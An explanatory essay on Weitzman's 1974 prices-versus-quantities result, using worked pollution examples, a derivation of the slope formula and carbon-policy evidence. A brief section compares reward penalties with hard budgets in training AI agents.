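# Prices versus quantities: why a penalty and a cap stop being equivalent under uncertainty

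## Two ways to limit a harm, and why they agree when everything is known

Economists use "prices versus quantities" to describe the choice between charging for each unit of a harmful activity and capping its total amount. The standard example is pollution. A government that wants a factory to emit less smoke can tax each unit of smoke or set a quota. If the government knows exactly how much harm the smoke does and what it would cost the factory to reduce it, either method can achieve the same result, because for every quota there is a tax that leads the factory to emit the same amount. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that this equivalence fails when the government is unsure of the factory's costs, and worked out which method then does worse. Arguments over carbon taxes and emissions trading still start from that result. It is also relevant to AI systems,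 whose designers can penalise a bad side effect or cap it.

### The two instruments

A price instrument is a charge per unit of harm, or a payment per unit of clean-up, and those who face it choose the amount. A quantity instrument, or cap, sets a fixed limit or target for the amount, regardless of what it costs to meet. In *Prices versus quantities*, the legal scholar Shi-Ling Hsu traces the first idea to A. C. Pigou, who proposed taxing pollution in 1920, and the modern form of the second to J. H. Dales, who proposed letting polluters trade a limited stock of permits in 1968.

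Both methods are in wide use. Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland brought in carbon taxes between 1990 and 1992. The European Union runs a "cap-and-trade" system, in which the authorities fix total emissions, issue permits for that total and let firms trade them. When Hsu wrote, it applied to more than 11,000 emitters. A tax fixes the price of emitting and lets total emissions vary, while cap-and-trade fixes the total and lets the market set the price of permits.

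### A worked example

Suppose a plant would emit 30 units of smoke if left alone, and let q be the number of units it cleans up. Counting clean-up instead of smoke follows Weitzman's convention and doesn't affect the analysis, since a cap of 20 units of smoke is an order to clean up 10. Likewise, a tax of 50 on each unit of smoke gives the plant the same incentive to clean up one more unit as a payment of 50 for each unit of clean-up, because the plant saves 50 under the tax and earns 50 under the payment.

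The marginal benefit of clean-up is the benefit of one more unit at a given level, q. Suppose it is 60 − q. The first unit is then worth about 60 to the people downwind, and each further unit is worth 1 less because the air is already cleaner. The marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. Suppose it is 20 + 3q. The plant makes the cheapest fixes first, so each further unit costs 3 more than the last. The slope of the marginal benefit or marginal cost is how fast it changes as the amount of clean-up changes. Here the slope is 1 for the benefit (downwards) and 3 for the cost (upwards). The slopes don't affect the choice of instrument when everything is known, but they determine it under uncertainty.

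Clean-up is worth doing as long as the benefit of the next unit exceeds its cost. At 5 units, the next one has a benefit of 55 and a cost of 35, so the plant should clean up more. At 15, the benefit is 45 and the cost is 65, so the plant has cleaned up too much. The two are equal when 60 − q = 20 + 3q, which gives q = 10, where both are 50.

A regulator who knows this can order 10 units and get them. Or the regulator can offer 50 per unit and name no quantity at all. The plant then cleans up as long as the next unit costs it less than 50, and stops where 20 + 3q = 50, which is again q = 10. Adding up the marginal figures from zero gives the totals:

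| Units of clean-up | Marginal benefit | Marginal cost | Net benefit to society | Plant's profit at a payment of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 55 | 35 | 150 | 112.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 150 |
| 15 | 45 | 65 | 150 | 112.5 |
| 20 | 40 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns measure different things, but they peak in the same row. The price instrument works because, at the right payment, the plant gains most at the same point where society does.

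Weitzman states the general condition as B′(q*) = C′(q*) = p*, where B and C are the total benefit and total cost of clean-up, a prime means "marginal", q* is the best amount of clean-up, and p* is the right price to announce. At the best amount, marginal benefit and marginal cost both equal that price.

A cap also implies a price. If the regulator lets the plant clean up one unit fewer than the required 10, the plant saves about 50 (48.5 for the whole unit, because marginal cost falls slightly as it cleans up less). The marginal gain from loosening a cap is called its shadow price, and here it equals the payment that would have produced the same clean-up. With full knowledge, even a badly chosen cap has the same result as a payment equal to its shadow price. An order for 12 units has a shadow price of 56, and a payment of 56 also produces 12 units of clean-up. Either way, society's net benefit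 is 192 instead of 200.

The order, the payment and the tax all lead to the same amount of clean-up, but they differ in who pays. Under the order, the plant bears a cost of 350. Under the payment, it receives 500 and comes out 150 ahead. Under a tax of 50 per unit on the 20 units it still emits, it pays 1,000 on top of the 350. Stavins (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Carbon-Pricing Policy*, points out that design can remove most of this difference. For instance, a tax that exempts the first 20 units of smoke leaves the plant with the same bill as an order, and the plant still cleans up 10 units. Stavins (2022), in *The Relative Merits of Carbon Pricing Instruments*, judged taxes and cap-and-trade systems of comparable design to be similar, and in some respects "fully equivalent".

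### Where the match needs convexity

In the example, marginal benefit falls and marginal cost rises with each unit. The first unit is worth more than it costs, but later units eventually cost more than they are worth. Because marginal cost rises, the total cost curve bends upwards, a property called convexity. Without convexity, a price can fail even when the regulator knows everything.

Suppose the plant gets better at clean-up as it does more, so that marginal cost is 55 − q/2. The best amount is still 10, where marginal benefit and marginal cost are both 50. An order for 10 still works, but a payment of 50 per unit does not. The early units cost the plant more than 50 each and the later ones less, so it would lose 25 by stopping at 10 but earns 75 by cleaning up all 30. Society ends up 75 worse off than with no clean-up. No other payment would produce 10 either, because the plant cleans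 up nothing if the payment is below 47.5 and everything if it is above.

Weitzman puts this problem in a footnote, but the exception is more awkward than that placement suggests because, as he notes there, such increasing returns are sometimes the reason for regulating an activity.

### What the regulator has to know

Weitzman rejects the common argument that prices demand less knowledge because the regulator names one figure and the firm works out the rest. In the example, the 10 and the 50 both come from the point where the same two curves cross, so the regulator needs to know both curves to find either number.

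To set the right tax, a regulator must know the cost of clean-up, although the tax seems to require knowledge only of the harm. *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (Baumol and Oates, 1971) gives the example of a factory that does 50 cents' worth of damage with each unit of output today, but would do 20 cents' worth with the right smoke controls. The correct tax is 20 cents, the marginal damage at the best level of smoke, and a tax of 50 cents would cut smoke too far. In the worked example, the first unit of clean-up is worth 60, so a regulator who looks only at present harm offers the plant 60 per unit, gets 13⅓ units and ends with a net benefit of about 178 instead of 200. To find the correct price of 50, the regulator also needs the cost curve.

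With many polluters, prices reduce the information a regulator needs, up to a point. Baumol and Oates imagine a city that wants to halve its sulphur dioxide emissions, where one factory can cut emissions at a tenth of another's marginal cost. Ordering each to cut by half would be wasteful. If the city instead raises a single emissions tax until the total has halved, the factory with lower costs does most of the cutting, and the city doesn't need to know either factory's costs. They also cite a calculation for water quality in which uniform charges cost about half as much as direct controls.

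Two things limit this argument. First, the city has already picked its target, and picking it well requires knowing both benefits and costs. Second, a cap can achieve the same saving if firms may trade permits. As Stavins notes, each firm then cuts until its marginal cost equals the permit price, just as it would cut until that cost equalled a tax. Baumol and Oates compare a single price with separate quotas for each factory, not prices with caps in general. The remaining argument for a price is that the city sends out one number instead of many quotas, which Weitzman calls "a pretty thin reed".

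### Why economists lean towards prices anyway

Theory gives no reason to favour either instrument when everything is known, so Weitzman was puzzled that the average Western economist had "at least a vague preference toward indirect control by prices". Other people, he wrote, leaned towards direct limits. Three years earlier, Baumol and Oates had written of the economist's "predilection" for the price mechanism.

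Economists still lean toward taxes, at least on carbon. *Heterogeneity in Expert Recommendations for Designing Carbon Pricing Policies across the Globe* (Nesje, Schmidt and Drupp, 2023) reports that 66 percent of a panel of American economists agreed in 2018 that carbon taxes were a better way to implement climate policy than cap-and-trade, and none disagreed. In a European panel two years later, 53 percent agreed and 11 percent disagreed. The paper's own survey reached 467 researchers who had published on carbon pricing, of whom 49 percent recommended a tax and 29 percent some form of cap-and-trade. The economists among them were no more likely to favor taxes than the rest, which suggests that the preference is more than a habit of the discipline, though everyone in the sample knew the subject. A summary of the published study, University of Copenhagen's *Experts* (2025), adds that the preference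 is clear only in richer countries.

Newer evidence bears on the other half of Weitzman's remark. In *Understanding Support for Inefficient Environmental Policy Instruments*, Jiang, Lauletta and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of Americans to rank four ways of cutting power-plant emissions by the same 20 percent. About half ranked emission standards first, and only 6 percent ranked a tax on consumers first. Respondents expected taxes to add more to their electricity bills than standards would, and cap-and-trade to add about as much as standards. Environmental economists expected standards to add more than taxes and cap-and-trade as a group. The survey is an imperfect test of prices against quantities because cap-and-trade, itself a quantity instrument, was among the options that ranked below standards.

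Weitzman also argued that if prices were inherently better, companies under competitive pressure would use them internally, with each division buying from the others at set prices and maximising its own profit. Almost none did, and Ford and General Motors had tried this on a small scale and given it up. He concluded that the price system, as a way of allocating resources inside a firm, "does not itself pass the market test". He conceded in a footnote that this does not strictly follow, since firms may exist precisely because prices suit some activities badly.

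Capital budgets fit Weitzman's observation. Taggart's *Capital Allocation in Multidivision Firms* reports that companies commonly ration investment funds among their divisions when they could set a price for the money and let divisions take what they want. Internal carbon prices fit the observation less well. Semafor's *More companies put their own price on carbon emissions* (2025) counts 1,753 companies that report using one, including about half of the world's 500 largest. But some of these prices are hypothetical figures in the accounts that nobody pays, so they are weak evidence against Weitzman.

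### The same choice in training an AI system

Engineers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system, or agent, tries out actions and adjusts towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. To limit some harm the agent does, they can subtract λ times the harm from the reward, where λ is a fixed penalty weight. Or they can require that the harm not exceed k, the cost budget. For a sequence of actions, this second form is called a constrained Markov decision process. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) sets out the first form, with the agent's impact on the world as the harm. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) train language-model agents both ways, treating the computing resources an agent uses as the harm. One of their rewards subtracts a penalty for every unit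 used from the start, while another gives nothing once the agent has exceeded its budget. The equivalence between a penalty and a limit carries over too. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Position* that in convex problems, the best solution under a limit is also a best solution under the penalty when the weight equals the limit's shadow price.

All of this assumes that whoever sets the rule knows as much as whoever obeys it. Usually the plant knows more, because its engineers learn what clean-up costs by doing it, after the regulator has announced the rule. An agent in the middle of a task may also face a situation that its designers did not foresee when they chose λ or k. If clean-up costs more than the regulator believed, an order for 10 units still produces 10, but at a higher cost than anyone planned, while a payment of 50 produces fewer than 10 and leaves more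 smoke in the air. Neither amount is what the regulator would have chosen with the plant's knowledge, so we need to compare how far each is from that amount.

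## How to calculate which instrument loses less

Which instrument is better depends on how far the amount of clean-up under each is from the best amount, and on how much society loses from that gap. Weitzman's 1974 model lets us calculate both. It gives a short formula for Δ, the advantage of prices, which is the expected net benefit under the best single price minus the expected net benefit under the best single quantity.

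### The model

Cleaning up q units costs C(q, θ) and has benefits of B(q, η). The regulator doesn't know θ (theta), which affects the cost, or η (eta), which affects the benefit. For example, θ might be how well an untried filter performs, and η might be the weather, which affects how much harm the smoke does. Weitzman assumes that θ and η are independent, meaning that learning one gives no information about the other, because they probably have quite different causes.

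The regulator first announces a single number, either an amount of cleanup or a price. The plant then learns θ. It cleans up the required amount if the regulator set one, but under a price it cleans up until its marginal cost, which now includes the effect of θ, equals the price.

Weitzman thinks of θ more as a gap in information than as luck. The regulator could narrow the gap with research, but new sources of uncertainty keep appearing.

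The regulator aims to maximise expected net benefit, the probability-weighted average of benefit minus cost over all possible outcomes. This requires the regulator to have probabilities for those outcomes. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, argues that present uncertainty about the climate is too severe to justify assigning any probabilities, and redoes the comparison using a decision rule designed for such conditions.

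### Why the problem is second-best

A regulator who could send any message would do better than either instrument allows by sending a conditional one, such as "clean up 7 units if your costs turn out high and 13 if they turn out low". A complete set of such conditions could specify either amounts or prices, since both would produce the best amount of cleanup in every state of the world.

Weitzman gives several reasons why regulators don't do this. Such a contract is expensive to draw up and hard to understand, and θ is hard to quantify. Often only the plant knows θ, and if it may clean up less when its costs are high, it has a reason to report high costs. By the time the regulator finished the list, circumstances would have changed enough to require a new one.

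Weitzman therefore looks for the best single price and the best single quantity. Economists call this a second-best problem, one of finding the best available option when the ideal is ruled out. He concedes that theory doesn't single out these two messages, but they are simple and familiar, and he assumes that anything more complicated would cost too much to be worthwhile. The assumption matters because *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2002) argues that his case for quantities holds only if the state must charge the same rate for every unit of harm.

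If the regulator could revise the penalty or cap continually and the plant could respond at once, the choice of instrument wouldn't matter. In practice, the penalty or cap stays fixed until the next revision, and the losses continue until then.

### A case where the price loses less

In the worked example, marginal benefit is 60 − q and marginal cost is 20 + 3q. Suppose now that 20 + 3q is only what the regulator expects on average. The true marginal cost is equally likely to be 12 higher at every level of q (32 + 3q) or 12 lower (8 + 3q). This difference of 12 is the cost shock.

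The regulator's best order is still 10 units, where marginal benefit equals expected marginal cost, and the best payment is still 50 per unit. A plant paid 50 per unit stops at 6 units if costs are high, where 32 + 3q = 50, and at 14 units if costs are low, where 8 + 3q = 50. A regulator who knew the shock would set marginal benefit equal to true marginal cost. With high costs, 60 − q = 32 + 3q gives 7 units, and with low costs, 60 − q = 8 + 3q gives 13.

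| | Ideal | Order for 10 | Payment of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up if costs are high | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Net benefit if costs are high | 98 | 80 | 96 |
| Clean-up if costs are low | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| Net benefit if costs are low | 338 | 320 | 336 |
| Average net benefit | 218 | 200 | 216 |

In each state, the order loses 18 compared with the ideal, and the payment loses 2. The advantage of prices is therefore Δ = 18 − 2 = +16.

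*Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments* (Adar and Griffin, 1976) measures such losses as the areas of triangles on a graph of the two marginal curves. In the high-cost state under the order, the tenth unit costs about 62 and brings a benefit of about 50, a waste of 12. The waste per unit shrinks steadily to zero at the ideal of 7 units, so the loss is a triangle with a height of 12, a base of 3 and an area of 18. Under the payment in the same state, the plant stops at 6 units, one short of the ideal, where another unit would bring 54 and cost 50. This loss is a triangle with a height of 4, a base of 1 and an area of 2.

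### A case where the order loses less

Now suppose marginal benefit is steeper than marginal cost. Marginal benefit is 80 − 3q, and marginal cost is 40 + q, plus or minus a shock of 4. The expected curves still cross at 10 units, where both equal 50, so the regulator announces the same order or the same payment as before.

The plant's response to the payment is also the same. With high costs it stops at 6 units, where 44 + q = 50, and with low costs it stops at 14, where 36 + q = 50. But the ideal quantity is now 9 units with high costs, where 80 − 3q = 44 + q, and 11 with low costs, where 80 − 3q = 36 + q.

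| | Ideal | Order for 10 | Payment of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up if costs are high | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Net benefit if costs are high | 162 | 160 | 144 |
| Clean-up if costs are low | 11 | 10 | 14 |
| Net benefit if costs are low | 242 | 240 | 224 |
| Average net benefit | 202 | 200 | 184 |

The losses are now reversed, at 2 in each state under the order and 18 under the payment, so Δ = 184 − 200 = −16.

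In both cases, the plant cleans up 10 units under the order and either 6 or 14 under the payment, depending on its costs. The cases differ in how much clean-up *should* change when costs change. When costs are high, clean-up should fall, but under the order it stays at 10. Under the payment it falls too far, because the plant still earns 50 per unit even though another unit becomes more valuable to people downwind as clean-up falls. That value rises slowly in the first case, so the plant cuts back only slightly too much. It rises quickly in the second, where a plant that stops at 6 units passes up a unit worth 62 that would have cost it 50.

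### Deriving the formula

Let q̂ be the best order, the amount at which expected marginal benefit equals expected marginal cost. Weitzman replaces the true cost and benefit functions with quadratic approximations around that point:

C(q, θ) ≈ a(θ) + (C′ + α(θ))(q − q̂) + (C″/2)(q − q̂)²

B(q, η) ≈ b(η) + (B′ + β(η))(q − q̂) + (B″/2)(q − q̂)²

Here C′ and B′ are the expected marginal cost and marginal benefit at q̂, and C″ and B″ are their slopes, all constants. B″ is negative because marginal benefit falls as clean-up increases. The terms a(θ) and b(η) shift total cost and total benefit by amounts that don't depend on q, so they cancel when comparing instruments. The remaining terms are α(θ), the cost shock, and β(η), the corresponding shock to marginal benefit, both of which average zero.

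The marginal cost that follows from the first equation is

C′ + α + C″(q − q̂),

a straight line that the shock moves up or down without tilting. In the first pollution case, q̂ is 10, C′ and B′ are both 50, C″ is 3, B″ is −1 and α is +12 or −12.

**The plant's response.** Faced with a price p, the plant cleans up until marginal cost equals p. Solving C′ + α + C″(q − q̂) = p for q gives

q = q̂ + (p − C′ − α)/C″.

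**The best price.** A change in p moves the plant's average output, but it has no effect on how far a given shock pushes output away from that average, which is always α/C″. The regulator should therefore choose the p that puts the average where it does most good, at q̂, and that price is C′. Under the best price the plant cleans up

q̂ − α/C″.

With a shock of +12 and a slope of 3, this is 10 − 4 = 6, as before.

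**Substitution.** Under the order, q − q̂ is zero. Under the price it is −α/C″. Putting −α/C″ into the two approximations shows how much benefit and cost change when the regulator switches from the order to the price:

Change in benefit = −(B′ + β)α/C″ + B″α²/(2C″²)

Change in cost = −C′α/C″ − α²/(2C″)

Subtract the second line from the first. B′ and C′ are equal, because that is how the regulator chose q̂, so the terms containing them cancel. What is left is

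−αβ/C″ + B″α²/(2C″²) + α²/(2C″).

**Averaging.** The average of αβ is zero, because the two shocks are independent and each averages zero. The average of α² is the variance of the cost shock, written σ². Hence

Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″) = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

In the first case, σ² is 12² = 144, and the formula gives 144 × (−1 + 3)/(2 × 9) = +16. In the second, σ² is 4² = 16, B″ is −3 and C″ is 1, so the formula gives 16 × (−3 + 1)/2 = −16. Both results match the tables.

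### What each term does

The two terms of the formula measure two effects of letting the plant choose how much to clean up. The term σ²/(2C″) is the expected saving in cost. A plant that cleans up less when clean-up is expensive and more when it is cheap spends less on average than one that always does 10 units. In the first case its average cost falls from 350 to 326, a saving of 24. The term σ²B″/(2C″²) is negative and represents the benefit lost because the amount of clean-up varies. The people downwind lose more when clean-up falls from 10 to 6 than they gain when it rises from 10 to 14, so their average benefit falls from 550 to 542, and Δ is 24 − 8. In the second case the plant saves 8 and the people downwind lose 24.

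Since σ² and C″² are always positive, the sign of Δ depends only on B″ + C″. The price is better if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and the order is better if marginal benefit is steeper. A regulator can apply this slope rule without knowing how large the shocks are likely to be. Doubling their variance, σ², doubles the loss from picking the wrong instrument, and as σ² approaches zero the two instruments become equivalent again.

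Comparing the distances directly gives the same rule. If b and c are the sizes of the two slopes, as in Weitzman's later paper *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (2018), a shock of α should change clean-up by α/(b + c). The order leaves clean-up unchanged, so it misses the ideal by that full amount. The price changes clean-up by α/c, which overshoots the ideal by b/c times the order's miss. Losses grow with the square of the distance, so the price loses (b/c)² times as much as the order, which is one ninth as much in the first pollution case and nine times as much in the second. When the slopes are equal, the price changes clean-up by exactly twice the ideal amount, and the two instruments lose the same.

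The slope of marginal cost appears twice in the formula, with opposing effects. A steeper slope helps the price relative to the order, but it also shrinks the plant's response to any shock, which makes the difference between the two instruments smaller. The table varies only this slope, holding the slope of marginal benefit at 1 and the shock at 4 up or down.

| Slope of marginal cost | Change in clean-up under the price | Δ |
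|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | −16 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | +2 |
| 4 | 1 | +1.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | +0.4 |

For a given slope of marginal benefit, the possible gain from choosing a price is limited (here to 2), while the possible loss is unlimited. When marginal cost is nearly flat, a small error in the price produces far too much clean-up or far too little. Δ can be very large and positive only if both slopes are close to zero and the benefit's slope is the smaller. Weitzman thought that prices could be a "disastrous choice" much more often than quantities could, and that many planners who were unsure of the slopes would therefore prefer quantities.

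He supports the point in a footnote that lets the slope of marginal cost vary at random too. If that variation is independent of the shock α, the expected saving in cost stays the same, but the expected loss of benefit is multiplied by 1 + δ², where δ² measures the uncertainty about how strongly the plant will respond to a price. In the first pollution case, the loss of 8 would have to triple before the order did as well as the price, so only a great deal of uncertainty about the slope would reverse the answer. Where the two slopes are close, much less uncertainty would reverse it.

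### Why uncertainty about benefits drops out

The formula includes the variance of the cost shock but no term for the benefit shock. This seems odd at first, since regulators often know less about the harm from pollution than about the cost of reducing it. Adar and Griffin explain the asymmetry by considering a regulator who knows the cost curve exactly and is unsure only of the damage.

Suppose that marginal cost is known to be 20 + 3q, and marginal benefit is 60 − q with a shock of 12 up or down. The ideal quantity is 13 units if the benefit is high and 7 if it is low. An order for 10 units produces 10 in both states. So does a payment of 50 per unit, because the plant's decision depends on the payment and its own costs, and the shock changes neither. Each instrument therefore loses 18 in each state, so uncertainty about the benefit gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

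When both costs and benefits are uncertain, clean-up varies under a price, and the benefit shock changes the value of each unit added or lost. If the shocks are independent, these changes average out. If high costs lead the plant to clean up 4 fewer units, those units are as likely to be worth more than expected as less. The term −αβ/C″ in the derivation represents this effect, and it drops out only because the shocks are independent. If costs tend to be high when clean-up is most valuable, the term stays in the formula and counts against the price.

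### How far to trust the approximation

In the two pollution cases, the formula matches the tables exactly because the marginal curves are straight lines and the shock moves the cost line up or down without tilting it. Adar and Griffin derive the same expression for straight lines without approximation, and they credit the economist Abba Lerner with the idea that relative slopes should matter. They also describe a situation in which such a shock is realistic. Suppose each unit of clean-up uses one bag of lime. If the price of lime rises by 12 per bag, marginal cost rises by 12 at every level of clean-up.

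Brozović, Sunding and Zilberman (2004), in *Prices versus Quantities Reconsidered*, point out that the calculation also assumes the regulated firm does exactly what the quota specifies. Many real limits only set a bound, and some firms stay well inside it. A plant under an order for *at least* 10 units would do more if the next unit saved it money. That never happens in the pollution cases, because the tenth unit costs the plant at least 38 in the first case and at least 46 in the second.

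Other shocks make the formula inexact. Adar and Griffin consider one that multiplies marginal cost, which they find plausible because the technology for the most expensive clean-up is also the least proven. Suppose, in the first case, that marginal cost is 20 + 3q multiplied by either 1.24 or 0.76. At 10 units this is the same shock of 12 up or down, but it is larger at higher levels of clean-up and smaller at lower ones. The best payment falls from 50 to about 48.5 and the true Δ is about 16.5, so the formula, which gives 16, is still a good approximation. They note that if marginal cost is curved, the answer depends on more than the variance of the shock, and can depend, for example, on whether very high costs are more likely than very low ones. They advise repeating the calculation with several probability distributions to see whether the choice of instrument changes.

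Malcomson criticised the approximation in *A Critical Note on the Use of Approximations* (1978), and Weitzman's *Reply* (1978) appeared in the same issue of the journal, which had also published Weitzman's original paper. The approximation can be inaccurate because the formula uses the slopes at the target, while a price can move the plant far from the target, where the slopes may be quite different.

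Suppose that in the first case, smoke closes a road, at a cost of 40, whenever clean-up falls below 9 units. At 10 units the slopes are still 1 and 3, so the formula still gives +16. But a payment of 50 leads to only 6 units when costs are high, so the road closes half the time and average net benefit falls from 216 to 196. The regulator can keep the road open by raising the payment to 59. The plant then cleans up 9 units when costs are high and 17 when they are low, and average net benefit is 198. The order still yields 200, so the true Δ is −2 and the order is the better instrument, although the formula favours the payment.

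Weitzman's 1974 paper had already excluded this by assuming that uncertainty about marginal cost is small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold over the whole range of output that can occur under the price. It cites work by the economist Paul Samuelson for a rigorous defence. Halving a shock cuts its square to a quarter and its cube to an eighth, so for small shocks the terms that the approximation leaves out become negligible beside those it keeps. In the road example, a shock of 3 instead of 12 would lead the plant to do 9 or 11 units. The road would stay open, and Δ would be exactly the +1 that the formula gives.

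This defence is sound, but it covers only small shocks, and because Δ is proportional to σ², choosing the better instrument then gains little. For large shocks, later research on curved marginal costs and benefits gives the formula some support. According to Weitzman's 2018 summary, that research "by and large" preserved the original insight that steep marginal benefits favour quantities and steep marginal costs favour prices. A threshold like the closed road can still overturn this general tendency in a particular case, so a regulator needs to know the slopes across the whole range through which a price could move the plant, which is 6 to 14 units in both pollution cases.

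## How to judge the slopes

Regulators usually have to infer the slopes from what they know about the harm and the technology for reducing it. A steep marginal benefit curve is easy to confuse with a high one. Even for a poison that does terrible damage, the curve is flat if each kilogram kept out of the water prevents as much damage as the one before.

The choice of units doesn't affect which slope is steeper. Counting in kilograms instead of tonnes divides both slopes by a million, so a slope is steep or flat only relative to the other one.

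### What makes marginal benefit steep or flat

The marginal benefit curve is steep near a threshold. Weitzman gives the example of a river that is just too dirty for swimming. If clean-up falls slightly short, nobody can swim, but once the water is clean enough, further clean-up adds much less.

Emergencies often involve a threshold too. Suppose a rescue operation needs a certain number of flights. Ordering every airline and every branch of the military to provide some is wasteful, because some could fly more cheaply than others. Offering a price per flight would give the work to the cheapest, but the organisers wouldn't know how many flights they would get. Too few would be disastrous, while extra flights would add nothing, so Weitzman prefers the order despite the waste.

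The same problem arises when parts have to match. If a factory makes fewer specialised ball bearings than a production plan requires, machines and materials further down the line stand idle, and the loss far exceeds the value of the missing bearings. Any surplus goes into storage. A reserve only changes the point at which the shortage begins. The effect is strongest for parts many stages away from the final product and hard to replace.

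Marginal benefit is flat when each unit does about the same amount of good. This can happen when a substitute is available. If a company can buy or sell any number of bearings elsewhere at a fixed price, one more bearing is worth that price to it, however many it has made. Substitutes take time to arrange, so a curve that is steep this month may be much flatter over ten years.

### What makes marginal cost steep or flat

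Marginal cost is nearly flat when a plant can clean up more by repeating what it already does, such as adding another identical filter. It is steep near capacity, when every filter is running and one more unit of clean-up would require a new building.

Some plants have only a few clean-up methods. Suppose a plant can clean up 10 units at a cost of 30 each, another 10 at 50 each and a final 10 at 70 each. A payment of 49 per unit then produces 10 units of clean-up and a payment of 51 produces 20, but no payment reliably produces 15. Weitzman thought quantities tend to work better with such costs. A price can do better only if the plant has enough methods for its cost per unit to rise, step by step, faster than marginal benefit falls.

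### The limiting cases

In the table's first row, both slopes are 1, the expected curves cross at 10 units and a price of 50, and the cost shock is plus or minus 2. Each later row changes one slope.

| Case | Slope of marginal benefit | Slope of marginal cost | Clean-up under a payment of 50 | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal slopes | 1 | 1 | 8 or 12 | 0 |
| Nearly linear costs | 1 | 0.4 | 5 or 15 | −7.5 |
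| Sharply bent benefits | 10 | 1 | 8 or 12 | −18 |
| Linear benefits | 0 | 1 | 8 or 12 | +2 |
| Very steep marginal cost | 1 | 20 | 9.9 or 10.1 | +0.1 |

When total cost is nearly linear, marginal cost is nearly flat, so a small shock to it moves clean-up a long way under a price. A sharp bend in total benefit at the target doesn't change how far clean-up moves, but each missing unit does society much more harm. In the extreme case, the benefit curve has a kink at the target, and any deviation causes a large loss. A cap avoids both problems because it fixes the amount of clean-up.

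A price works best when benefits are linear. If every unit of clean-up is worth 50, the regulator can offer 50 per unit and the plant will do the ideal amount whatever its costs turn out to be. An order can't do this, because the ideal amount depends on costs that the regulator doesn't know.

When marginal cost rises very steeply, the plant does almost the same amount under either instrument. Weitzman concluded that the choice should then depend on other considerations, such as politics or ease of enforcement.

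### Are prices the more dangerous choice?

Either nearly linear costs or sharply curved benefits are enough to make Δ large and negative, but no single condition makes it large and positive. Weitzman therefore thought prices were more likely than quantities to fail disastrously. That view follows from his formula, but the formula exaggerates how bad the failure would be and depends on a particular kind of shock.

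As marginal cost becomes flat, the formula's loss from using a price grows to infinity, because the formula puts no limits on clean-up. A real plant can't clean up less than nothing or more than all its smoke. Suppose a plant emits 30 units, the marginal benefit of cleaning up q units is 60 − q, and every unit costs the same to clean up, either 48 or 52 with equal probability. An order to clean up 10 units yields an average net benefit of 50. A payment of 50 per unit leads the plant to clean up everything if the cost is 48 and nothing if it is 52, for an average net benefit of −45. But a regulator who knew that costs were flat would offer less than 48, get no clean-up, and forgo only the order's net benefit of 50. The best price can never do worse than having no rule. A price does serious damage when the regulator has misjudged the slope, and Weitzman had such regulators in mind.

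The kind of shock matters more. In the formula, the regulator is wrong about the cost of each unit of clean-up, but the regulator may instead be wrong about how much smoke the plant would emit if left alone. Suppose the plant would emit 26 or 34 units instead of the expected 30. A cap of 20 units then requires 6 or 14 units of clean-up, while a tax leads to the same clean-up in both cases and lets the smoke vary.

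An error of this kind changes marginal cost, at any given level of smoke, by the error times the slope C″. The variance σ² is therefore C″² times s², where s² is the variance of uncontrolled smoke. Substituting this into the formula cancels the C″² in the denominator and leaves

Δ = s²(B″ + C″)/2.

The sign is the same as before, but a steep marginal cost curve now makes Δ large. The next table compares the two formulas with the slope of marginal benefit fixed at 1.

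| Slope of marginal cost | Δ if unit cost is 4 higher or lower | Δ if uncontrolled smoke is 4 units higher or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −16 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +1.5 | +24 |
| 20 | +0.4 | +152 |

In the last column, a cap can cause losses as large as a price can. If the plant unexpectedly produces more smoke, the cap forces it to clean up the extra smoke at rapidly rising cost. Pizer argues in a footnote to *Climate Change Catastrophes* (2003) that cost shocks in climate policy are mostly of this kind. For such shocks, Weitzman's asymmetry disappears.

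Hill defends quantities on different grounds. Suppose the regulator knows only upper and lower bounds on clean-up costs and on the slope of marginal cost, and ranks each instrument by its worst case. The best price then never beats the best cap. If costs are as high as they could be, the price does no better than the cap. If marginal cost flattens out beyond some point, the price may also produce far more clean-up than is worthwhile. Hill thinks this describes climate policy, and reports that a lead author on the relevant chapter from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, knew of no established results on the slope of marginal cost. But Hill's conclusion depends in large part on the ranking rule. Under a price, clean-up expands when it turns out to be cheap, and a regulator who looks only at the worst case ignores this advantage. If the regulator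 can assign a single set of probabilities, Hill's comparison reduces to Weitzman's.

### A carbon tax against a carbon cap

Climate policy shows how economists judge the slopes. The damage from greenhouse gases depends on the total amount in the atmosphere, and one year's emissions add little to that total. In 1995, the atmosphere held about 760 billion tons of carbon, and the world emitted about 10 billion. Even if all emissions had stopped that year, the total would have been only about 1 percent lower, so the last ton avoided would have prevented almost as much damage as the first. The harm from soot, by contrast, depends on how much people emit that year.

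The marginal cost of cutting emissions within a year rises much faster than the marginal benefit falls, since people make the cheapest cuts first. In *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, Pizer (1997) estimated that in 2010 each further billion tons of cuts would raise marginal cost by $5.40 per ton and lower marginal benefit by about a tenth of a cent per ton. The slope rule therefore strongly favours a tax. Weitzman called the marginal benefit curve "very flat" in 2018. Karp and Traeger quote him in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, but they dispute that a flat curve settles the choice when cost shocks persist.

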